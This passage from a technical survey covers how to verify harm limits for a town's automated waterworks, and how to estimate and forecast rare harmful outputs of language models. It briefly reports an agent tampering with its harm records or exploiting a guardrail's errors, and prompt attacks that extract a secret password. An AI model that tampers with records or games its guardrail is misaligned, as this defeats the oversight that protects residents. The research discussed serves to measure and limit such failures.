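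Counts of injured residents are enough for any limit on H. They also show how badly off the worst-off resident is at a given moment, since that depends only on which states have residents in them. But the counts don't track individuals over time, so one ill resident in spring and one in autumn could be the same person or two different people. To find the harm each person has accumulated, the model has to include past harm in each resident's state and count the residents in each state.

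Counts alone also cannot distinguish Policy B from Policy D. Treating residents as interchangeable gives each an expected harm of E[H] / n, which is 0.001 under both policies. This figure is correct for Policy D but wrong for Policy B, because Policy B's victim is not interchangeable with the other residents.

### Following one resident

A model can track one tagged resident individually and count the injuries among the others. If each resident is either injured or unharmed, the tagged resident has two possible states and the count for the other 999 has 1,000 possible values, so the model has 2,000 states. It gives both the tagged resident's risk and the distribution of H. For Policy B, we would run the model twice, first tagging the known victim and then any other resident.

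Baier, Daum and colleagues (2012), in *Chiefly Symmetric*, used this method for computer processes that compete for a lock, which admits one process at a time. Their full model of five processes had 199 million states and took about 20 hours to build. Following one process and counting the other four reduced the model to 8.6 million states, which a purpose-built program generated in 90 seconds.

The reduced model grew to 387 million states with eight processes, but had only about 190,000 with ten and 1.6 million with 10,000. This is probably because most processes in a large group are waiting for the lock, so few different sets of counts occur. Counting may save much less when people act independently and occupy many different states.

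Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, replace the counts with averages. They divide each count by the population size, N, to get the fraction of people in each state. As N grows, random fluctuations in these fractions disappear, and the fractions follow a differential equation. One person's state still changes randomly, but it depends on everybody else only through the fractions. The verifier therefore needs only a small Markov chain for one person, with rates that change over time.

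For example, suppose an infection spreads through the town. Let x be the fraction of residents infected, and let each healthy resident catch the infection at a rate of 0.2x per day. The fraction then follows

dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x).

If x starts at 0.01, it reaches about 0.069 after ten days. Let p be the probability that a tagged resident, healthy at the start, is still healthy. It follows

dp/dt = −0.2x × p,

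and falls from 1 to about 0.94. The resident's risk is therefore about 6 per cent. The calculation uses two equations, whether the town has 1,000 residents or a million.

Over any fixed period, the probability that the approximate process ever differs from the tagged person's true process approaches zero as N grows. The known bounds on the error for a given N are very loose, but Bortolussi and Hillston found the approximation quite precise in a system of 15 clients and servers.

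Bortolussi and Hillston (2015), in *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models*, extend the 2012 method from the probability of events to one person's expected accumulated cost, which can serve as E[h_i]. This adds one equation, in which the expected cost grows at each state's cost rate times the probability of being in that state, plus each event's cost times its expected frequency, summed over all states and events. In their example, members of a bike-sharing scheme pay for the time they use a bike. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) improves accuracy for finite populations by also approximating the variation around the average.

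The basic fluid method works for the individual risk bound and, after summing residents' expected harms, for the expected-harm bound. It does not work for chance constraints or CVaR bounds on H, because the differential equation removes the variation in the total.

It also assumes that each event involves a fixed number of people, however large the population. In the limit of a large population, the members of any fixed group of tagged people behave independently, given the fractions. Policy C's valve breaks the fixed-number assumption by injuring everybody at once. If we replaced the stuck valve with separate injuries at the same average rate, each resident's risk would still be 0.001, but Policy C would become Policy A. To avoid this, we can keep the valve as a separate random variable, do the calculation once for each of its conditions, and weight the results by their probabilities.

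### When residents differ in ways the model omits

Both counting residents and applying one tagged resident's result to everyone assume that people in the same state are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same chance of each next step and the policy treats them alike. Bortolussi and Hillston allow for known differences by giving each class of people its own set of states. This adds only a few differential equations, but it multiplies the number of states in a model that keeps exact counts. If the town has ten classes of 100 residents, each injured or unharmed, there are 101^10 possible sets of counts, or about 10^20, instead of 1,001 for a single class of 1,000.

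The assumption fails if vulnerable people differ in a trait that the model omits. Suppose 50 residents have weak kidneys and a 0.0105 risk of injury, while the other 950 have a risk of 0.0005. The expected number of injuries is 0.525 + 0.475 = 1, so a model without this trait assigns everyone a risk of 0.001. Under an individual risk bound of 0.005, the verifier would approve the policy even though 50 people face more than twice the permitted risk.

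We can limit this error without knowing who is vulnerable. If at least m people each face the highest risk, that risk is at most E[H] / m. With at least 50 such people, E[H] ≤ 0.05 guarantees that no one's risk exceeds 0.001. This limit on E[H] is 20 times stricter than the one needed if everyone faced the same risk, but 50 times looser than the one needed if a single person might bear all the harm.

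Adding more traits to the model does not fully solve the problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the example of estimating the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer might use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the estimate depends on which traits the insurer selects. If the insurer includes all of Sam's traits, he is the only person in his class. The model then has no death rate to use for him and must estimate his risk from assumptions about how the traits combine.

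Omitting a trait can also make the predicted total wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents are sensitive to an additive and each has a 50 per cent chance of injury every month until injured, while everyone else is safe. The expected number of injuries is 50 in the first month and 25 in the second, because about half of the sensitive residents have already been injured. A modeller who ignored sensitivity and applied the second month's rate among the 950 uninjured residents to a similar town would predict 26 injuries in its first month, about half the expected number.

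## How model error and limited testing weaken each bound

A world model can contain every variable that a limit needs and still give the wrong probabilities. The verifier's proof then holds for the model, but the limit may be exceeded in the town. Some limits are much more sensitive to such errors than others, and some need more testing.

### Errors in the probabilities

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is also the smallest amount of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the model's distribution over the year's outcomes is within distance ε of the true one, and total harm H lies between 0 and M.

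Exceeding a threshold k is an event, so the estimate of P(H > k) is wrong by at most ε. The same limit applies to the error in each resident's estimated risk of injury.

When harm H is a whole number from 0 to M, E[H] is the sum of P(H > k) for k from 0 to M − 1. Each of the M terms is wrong by at most ε, so expected harm is wrong by at most εM. The same bound holds for harm that varies continuously, with an integral over k in place of the sum.

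The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives CVaR as the minimum over t of t + E[max(H − t, 0)] / α. For any t between 0 and M, the excess over t is at most M, so its average is wrong by at most εM, which becomes εM/α after dividing by α. This holds for every such t, so the minimum is also wrong by at most εM/α. Once ε reaches α, this error is at least M, and the model gives no upper bound on CVaR below M, the maximum loss. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

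The worst case has no such protection. If the modellers omit one possible outcome, however improbable, the true highest harm can be M when the modelled highest harm is 0.

| Quantity | Largest error | With ε = 0.001, M = 1,000, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| P(H > k) | ε | 0.001 |
| a resident's risk of injury | ε | 0.001 |
| E[H] | εM | 1 |
| CVaR | εM/α, never above M | 100 |
| highest possible H | M | 1,000 |

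Policy C shows that errors can be this large. Suppose the modellers forgot that the valve can stick, so their model describes a harmless policy. The model differs from the truth by ε = 0.001 and gives 0 for every quantity in the table. For any threshold k below 1,000, the true values under Policy C equal those in the right-hand column.

With this mistake, the town would still meet P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01, an expected-harm limit of 2 and an individual risk limit of 0.01, but it would exceed a CVaR limit of 10 by a factor of ten. People use CVaR because it is sensitive to rare disasters, and that also makes it sensitive to this error. If harm has no maximum, even a tiny ε leaves expected harm and CVaR without an upper bound.

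Errors also build up over time. If the model's probabilities for a single day can be wrong by up to ε for any state and action, its distribution over a whole year can be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^365, which is nearly 365ε when ε is small. To keep the yearly error below 0.001, the daily probabilities must be accurate to about three in a million.

### Verification over a credal set

The verifier can allow for model error by using a credal set and requiring the limit to hold for every distribution in it. One such set contains every distribution within distance ε of the model's. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the exact worst case for expected harm over this set:

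highest E[H] = εM + (1 − ε) × CVaR_{1−ε}(H).

The worst distribution moves ε of probability from the least harmful outcomes to the maximum harm. With ε = 0.001, expected harm becomes 2 for Policies A and C and 1.999 for B and D, so all four still meet the limit of 2. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) builds the same worst case into a controller's objective.

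Moving the same probability raises CVaR at α = 0.01 to about 104 for Policy A, 101 for B and D, and 200 for C. With a CVaR limit of 10, the verifier would have to reject all four. It could approve Policy A only if ε were below about 0.00006. A CVaR bound already limits expected harm under errors that multiply the model's probabilities, but this set also includes outcomes the model gave zero probability.

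A credal set can also describe uncertainty about one part of the plant. In the earlier valve example, always replacing a sticking valve poisoned the town with probability 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, which met the limit of 0.001. Suppose tests show only that a replacement causes poisoning with probability between 0.002 and 0.012. The verifier must use 0.012, which gives 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012, so the policy fails. In larger models, the verifier picks the distribution that gives the highest value in each state. This lets an unknown probability vary from day to day even if it is constant in the plant, so the bound is safe but may be too strict.

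If the set is a short list of rival theories, it can matter whether the set also contains mixtures of them. Expected harm, individual risk and P(H > k) are linear in the distribution, so no mixture can be worse than the worst theory on the list. CVaR can be higher for a mixture than for any theory on the list. The two water treatments, for example, each had a CVaR of 5, but the CVaR rose to 6.25 when the system chose between them at random. A mixture that gives probability 0.5 to each of two theories predicting those same patterns of harm would also have a CVaR of 6.25.

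A limit of 6 is met if the town only wants to be safe under whichever theory is true, because it can then ignore the mixtures, but not if it counts its uncertainty about the theories as part of the risk.

### Bounds from plausible theories

A credal set may leave out the truth if it is too small, but making it too large may rule out every useful policy. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether we can bound the true probability of harm from an action without knowing which theory of the world is true. They use data to decide which theories to include in the set.

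Estimating risk without knowing which model is correct is like consulting a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their risk estimates could outvote the member who is right. Using the highest estimate is safe, but a member with an absurd theory could then veto everything. The solution is to use the highest estimate among the plausible theories.

The method starts with a finite or countable list of theories, each with a prior probability. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule updates each theory's probability to its posterior. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory assigns it a probability for each action. A guardrail blocks an action if the bound on its probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

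The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory then has the highest posterior and keeps it. The probability of harm is therefore at least as high under the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm as under the true theory, because that theory's product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. But the result does not establish how much data is enough.

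The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since an AI system's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result without it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. We can rank the theories from most to least probable and form a set by keeping each one whose posterior is at least a fraction κ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true probability.

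For example, suppose the waterworks has three theories about a new additive, which started with equal priors:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.90 | 0 |
| slightly risky | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| dangerous | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With κ = 0.005, all three theories remain and the bound is 0.1, guaranteed with a probability of about 98.5 per cent. With κ = 0.02, the dangerous theory is excluded and the bound falls to 0.001, guaranteed with a probability of about 94 per cent. The second bound is less cautious than the average over all three theories, which is 0.00109.

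The priors also shrink as the list of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95 per cent guarantee requires κ below 0.00005, so even very improbable theories can block an action.

### Testing the guardrails

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with 1,024 theories. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and its reward varied around an average equal to the number of those features that also appeared in a hidden list. A reward above a fixed threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the agent's goal of earning reward conflicted with safety.

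When κ was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When κ was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. At intermediate values of κ, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average over all theories, which avoided explosions entirely when its threshold was low. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the κ guardrail has a clear practical advantage over averaging.

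In the paper's tests, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a 0.1 probability of harm. Taking such an action 25 times causes an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93, so a limit on the risk of each action cannot replace a limit on the total risk over the year.

The guarantee also covers harm that varies in degree. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the highest expected harm, CVaR or individual risk across the set is at least the true value. For individual risk, this means taking the highest value for each resident separately.

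Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method. They do not have a bound on how overcautious it can become, and computing the posteriors and finding the most cautious plausible theory could take a lot of computation. A complete theory of the world may be too large to handle, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations. Somebody has to turn a definition of harm in ordinary language into something a theory can predict. A neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

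They also discuss faulty records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. If κ is small enough, both theories probably stay in the set until the records first fail. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### How many safe runs are enough

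Testing is the other common source of evidence. If a policy causes an accident with probability p in each run, n independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n runs are safe, setting this expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n.

A thousand simulated years without an accident show that the annual probability of an accident is at most about 0.003. Such a record would be unsurprising under Policy C, whose annual probability is 0.001, because it would occur with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.37. Showing that the annual probability is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 accident-free years. Even a policy with a true annual probability of 0.0001 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one accident during that longer test.

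The type of limit affects how long the test must be. Suppose nobody is injured in any run, but for all the testers know, an accident could injure the whole town:

| Limit | Highest acceptable p | Injury-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| E[h_i] ≤ 0.01 for everyone | 0.01 | about 300 |
| E[H] ≤ 2 | 0.002 | about 1,500 |
| CVaR ≤ 10 at α = 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
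| h_i ≤ 0.5 in every outcome | 0 | no number is enough |

A single serious injury during testing is enough to disprove a worst-case bound, but no number of safe runs can prove one, because n safe runs are compatible with an accident whose probability is below 3/n. Establishing the bound requires a proof that covers every outcome in the model.

No town can wait 300 years, so most of these runs would have to take place in a simulation. If n simulated years pass without an accident and the simulated probability of an accident is within ε of the real one, the real probability is at most about 3/n + ε. With ε = 0.001, no number of simulated years can bring this bound below 0.001. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tunes a system's settings so that its expected loss stays below a limit. It similarly uses total variation distance to bound how much this guarantee weakens when conditions change after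 testing.

### Estimating CVaR from samples

An estimate of CVaR uses mainly the worst fraction α of the data. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, it is the average of the ten worst runs. Policy C's true CVaR is 100, but the estimate is 0 if the 1,000 runs contain no accident (probability 0.37), 100 if they contain exactly one (also 0.37), and at least 200 if they contain two or more.

*Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) quotes Brown's (2007) bound on how far the true CVaR can exceed the estimate. With n runs, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(αn), while a similar bound for the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the town wants 95 per cent confidence that the true value is at most 10 injuries above the estimate. It would need about 15,000 runs for the mean, using Hoeffding's inequality, and about 20 million for CVaR at α = 0.01, using Brown's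 bound.

Such bounds allow for the worst possible distribution of harm, so they are often far too pessimistic. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that is tighter when CVaR is small compared with M. If the true CVaR is 10, this bound requires about 115,000 runs for the same accuracy. The number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/α.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the whole distribution of losses at once, without assuming its shape. The method sorts the observed losses and calculates, for each one, a lower bound on the probability that a new loss will be no larger. It assigns the remaining probability to the maximum possible loss, which must be known. With the chosen confidence, the resulting distribution is at least as bad as the true one. It therefore gives upper bounds on the mean, and on value-at-risk and CVaR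 for every α, so a regulator can change the measure after the test without collecting new data.

The bound's tightness depends on how it treats the largest losses. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality uses the same margin everywhere, about 0.043 after 1,000 runs at 95 per cent confidence. This is larger than α = 0.01, so the bound on CVaR is just M, and getting below M takes more than 18,000 runs. Snell and colleagues instead use the Berk–Jones statistic, which accounts for the smaller sample-to-sample variation in the probability of exceeding the largest observed losses. They also developed a version that ignores small losses to get a tighter bound on the tail.

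In an image-recognition test with losses from 0 to 1, the measured CVaR was between 0.21 and 0.23. The new version gave a guaranteed upper bound of 0.42, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is closely related to DKW, gave a looser bound of 0.97.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a CVaR limit to a language model's answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer removes those it rates as too toxic. If none is left, the model declines to answer. People rate the answers to a sample of prompts, and the method sets the scorer's cut-off so that an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the permitted level. The guarantee therefore holds even if the automatic scorer is unreliable.

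According to the paper's introduction, its guarantees hold for finite samples, but the main theorem holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity. This matters when disasters are rare. If 1,000 runs of Policy C contain no accident, the estimated CVaR and its estimated variance are both 0, so the formula would give an upper limit of 0, although the true CVaR is 100. The theorem assumes continuous losses, so it does not strictly apply to Policy C, but adding tiny harms to the safe years would satisfy that assumption and barely change the result.

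### Testing for each kind of person

Checking an individual risk limit requires data on each kind of person. Suppose testers try a dosing rule for a year on 300 residents chosen at random, and nobody is injured. If everyone has the same risk and injuries are independent, this shows that each person's risk is at most about 0.01. But under Policy B, the sample would leave out the known victim with probability 0.7.

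Testing each group separately requires more data. To show that the risk is at most 0.01 in each of ten groups, the testers need about 300 people per group. If they want 95 per cent confidence in all ten results together, they can require 99.5 per cent for each, which raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n. They then need about 530 people per group, or 5,300 in total, which is more than the town has. Snell and colleagues also calculate separate CVaR bounds for families in different financial situations.

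A simulation observes every resident in every run, so it avoids this shortage. But it cannot reveal a sensitivity that the model leaves out.

### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability. If a valve sticks with probability 0.001, the testers can simulate it sticking with probability 0.5 and count each resulting accident as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of an accident. The estimate is still correct on average. After 1,000 runs, its typical error is about 3 per cent of the true probability, compared with about 100 per cent for ordinary sampling. The method works only if the testers know which accidents to make more likely.

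Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They first show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

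To estimate the probability of harmful answers with fewer samples, researchers sampled from a less safe version of the model and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the less safe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from ordinary sampling would usually include no harmful ones.

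In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

### Forecasting failures that testing did not find

These methods estimate failures that are common enough to appear in a test. A widely used language model receives billions of queries, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of that number. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic prompts to estimate how often behaviours occur, loses resolution when the behaviours are rare enough.

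Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from smaller tests. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability is informative even if the test produces no harmful answer. They convert it to a score, −ln(ln(1/p)), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest score among many more queries.

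On such a line, ln(1/p) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001. The factor is then 3/4, so the forecast is about 0.006 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared it with a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

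| Result | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts as that average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

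The method also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. A chance constraint with k = 0 limits this probability, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the normal distribution. The forecasts have no confidence limits, so a verifier cannot treat them as upper bounds. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries.

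Even that assumption is not enough if some dangerous queries are too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models.

They divide the forecast's error into several parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query that appears only after deployment makes it too low, and a better forecasting method can't correct this if common queries contain no information about the rare ones. The stuck valve poses the same problem, because ordinary years under Policy C contain no warning of it.

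Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely.

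Training for predictability can also make a model more dangerous, because making the ordinary cases worse can correct a forecast that is too low. In a version without safeguards and with a fixed split between the two sets, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a query's risk. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training needs a set of queries as large as the deployment being predicted.

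## What stricter constraints cost, and how to combine them

Tightening a limit can remove policies from the permitted set but never add any, so the best remaining policy is no more useful than the previous best. A constraint is conservative to the extent that it rejects useful policies. It is infeasible if no available policy meets it.

The fast and slow water treatments from the one-state example show how large the loss can be. The fast treatment has a reward of 10 and the slow one has a reward of 6. Suppose the fast treatment injures one resident with probability 0.02 and the slow one is harmless. If the system chooses the fast treatment with probability x, its expected reward is 6 + 4x and its expected harm is 0.02x. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 2x when x is at most 0.5.

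| Limit | Highest permitted x | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10 |
| E[H] ≤ 0.01 | 0.5 | 8 |
| CVaR ≤ 0.5 at α = 0.01 | 0.25 | 7 |
| h_i ≤ 0.5 in every outcome | 0 | 6 |

The worst-case bound reduces reward by 4 units and expected injuries by 0.02. If the slow treatment had even a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone, no policy would satisfy the worst-case bound, while the other limits would permit almost the same policies as before.

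Some of the loss may come from the verifier's method rather than the limit. For example, a verifier that uses the union bound may reject Policy C under a joint limit that the policy meets. With a more exact proof, the verifier can accept such policies without loosening the limit.

### Harm with the system switched off

Stopping is an obvious fallback for a robot because it usually harms nobody, but shutting down a waterworks leaves people with untreated water, which also makes them ill. Suppose untreated water gives each resident an independent 0.003 chance of a serious illness during the year, and each illness counts as one unit of harm. Shutting down then leads to 3 expected illnesses and violates h_i ≤ 0.5, because any resident might fall ill. Policies A to D also violate this bound, so it is infeasible if the town has no other options.

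The specification therefore has to define whether it limits all harm or only the harm the system adds. Let b_i be the harm resident i would suffer in the same outcome if the system were off. The added harm is then max(0, h_i − b_i). Shutting down always makes this zero, so a limit on added harm is always feasible. But a worst-case bound on added harm rules out Policies A to D, because each could injure somebody who would have stayed healthy without treatment. Only shutting down satisfies the bound, although it raises expected injuries from 1 to 3.

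A limit on added risk is less rigid. The town could require that nobody's expected harm exceed what it would be with the system off, E[h_i] ≤ E[b_i]. Policies A, C and D pass because they lower everybody's risk from 0.003 to 0.001, while Policy B fails because it raises one resident's risk to 1. However, this limit becomes more lenient as the untreated water becomes more dangerous. Ammann's comparison with doing nothing has the same problem.

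A limit on all harm avoids this problem, but it has to specify the type of harm. Otherwise it would count traffic accidents and heart attacks, which no valve setting can prevent, and those alone might make it infeasible.

Designers must also decide what "off" means. If residents threw away their water filters when the town installed the system, switching it off now may be more dangerous than never having installed it. Measuring the baseline from today would then give the system a more lenient limit because residents have come to depend on it.

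### Average and tail costs in simulated robots

In practice, limiting the worst outcomes sacrifices more useful behaviour in some tasks than in others. Tetteh and Fleming studied this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), using Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with a reward for doing the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards, and every violation adds 1 to the cost for each step it lasts. An episode has up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25.

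The researchers ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst, which estimates CVaR at α = 0.1. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25. They applied the test to five standard algorithms, all of which try to keep the expected cost within the budget:

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return (total reward) | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth | Multiple of budget |
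|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
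| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these results is tail-safe. The highest figure, 18.2 times the budget, comes from a single run, but in a separate comparison in the paper, the same algorithm averaged 475, or 19 times the budget, over three runs on the same task.

Eight of the nine results also exceed the budget on average, so they mostly show algorithms missing their own target. Only CPO combines an acceptable mean with an unsafe tail, and it barely did the task. A clearer example comes from PointPush1, another navigation task, where SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76. At α = 0.1, CVaR can be at most ten times the mean, so nearly all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. (This robot also earned almost no reward.)

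Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well:

- Feasibility gating estimates in which states the robot can stay safe. It pursues reward there and minimizes predicted violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state adds the unspent part of the budget to the robot's observations, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the robot has overspent.
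- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- A per-state CVaR critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalizes its upper tail.

All four failed in the same way, with the robots no longer useful but still unsafe. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and was often higher than before. On PointButton1 it was between 200 and 420.

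The paper suggests that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing them also penalizes doing the task. This would explain the lost reward, but not why robots that achieve almost nothing remain unsafe. The paper does not test this, but a robot that stops inside a hazard may keep adding cost at every step, so stopping would be no safer for it than for the waterworks.

Results were much better in locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth average cost of 597 on HalfCheetah and 97 on Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC, which penalizes the highest predicted costs and explores actions whose results are uncertain, reduced these averages to 0 and 1. Its return was 2,868 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,255 for SAC-Lagrangian, and 877 on Hopper, compared with 1,164. A variant that penalized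 the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe on both tasks and had a return of 1,246 on Hopper, so a limit on the tail need not reduce the return there.

OQ-SAC was also tail-safe on Ant and in four of five runs on Walker2d, but on none of the four navigation tasks. The proposed explanation is that tail control works only when safe episodes with a high return are common. A runner can stay just below the speed limit in every episode, but on PointButton1 only 7 per cent of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe and had a high return.

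A tail-safe policy must keep at least 90 per cent of its episodes within the budget, since a CVaR bound implies the corresponding chance constraint. But meeting the chance constraint does not make a policy tail-safe. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 per cent of episodes were within the budget, yet the worst tenth averaged 116. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth average rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and that average reached 397.

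This evidence is thin. The hazard comparison and the 38 tests of stricter constraints used one training run per setting, and most other results rest on three runs. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

### Permitted policies that training fails to find

An algorithm may fail to find a policy that satisfies a constraint even when one exists, so a failed search does not show that the constraint is infeasible. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The cost limit is 5.

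If the guard is present with probability 0.1, the short route costs 3.8 on average, so it meets an expected-cost limit. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so a CVaR limit permits only the long route. An established CVaR method called WCSAC found the long route in only three of ten training runs, and in six when the guard probability was 0.15. In the other runs, it got stuck without taking either route. The paper attributes this to cautious exploration, since WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long route and so does not try it enough.

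The paper's own method, ORAC, trains several predictors of cost and reward and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. While exploring, it treats uncertain rewards as high and uncertain costs as low. It also gives cost less weight when the estimated tail cost is below the limit. The final policy does not rely on these optimistic assumptions. ORAC found the long route in eight of ten runs with the rarer guard and in all ten with the more common one. But it can break the limit during training, so the town would have to train it in a simulation.

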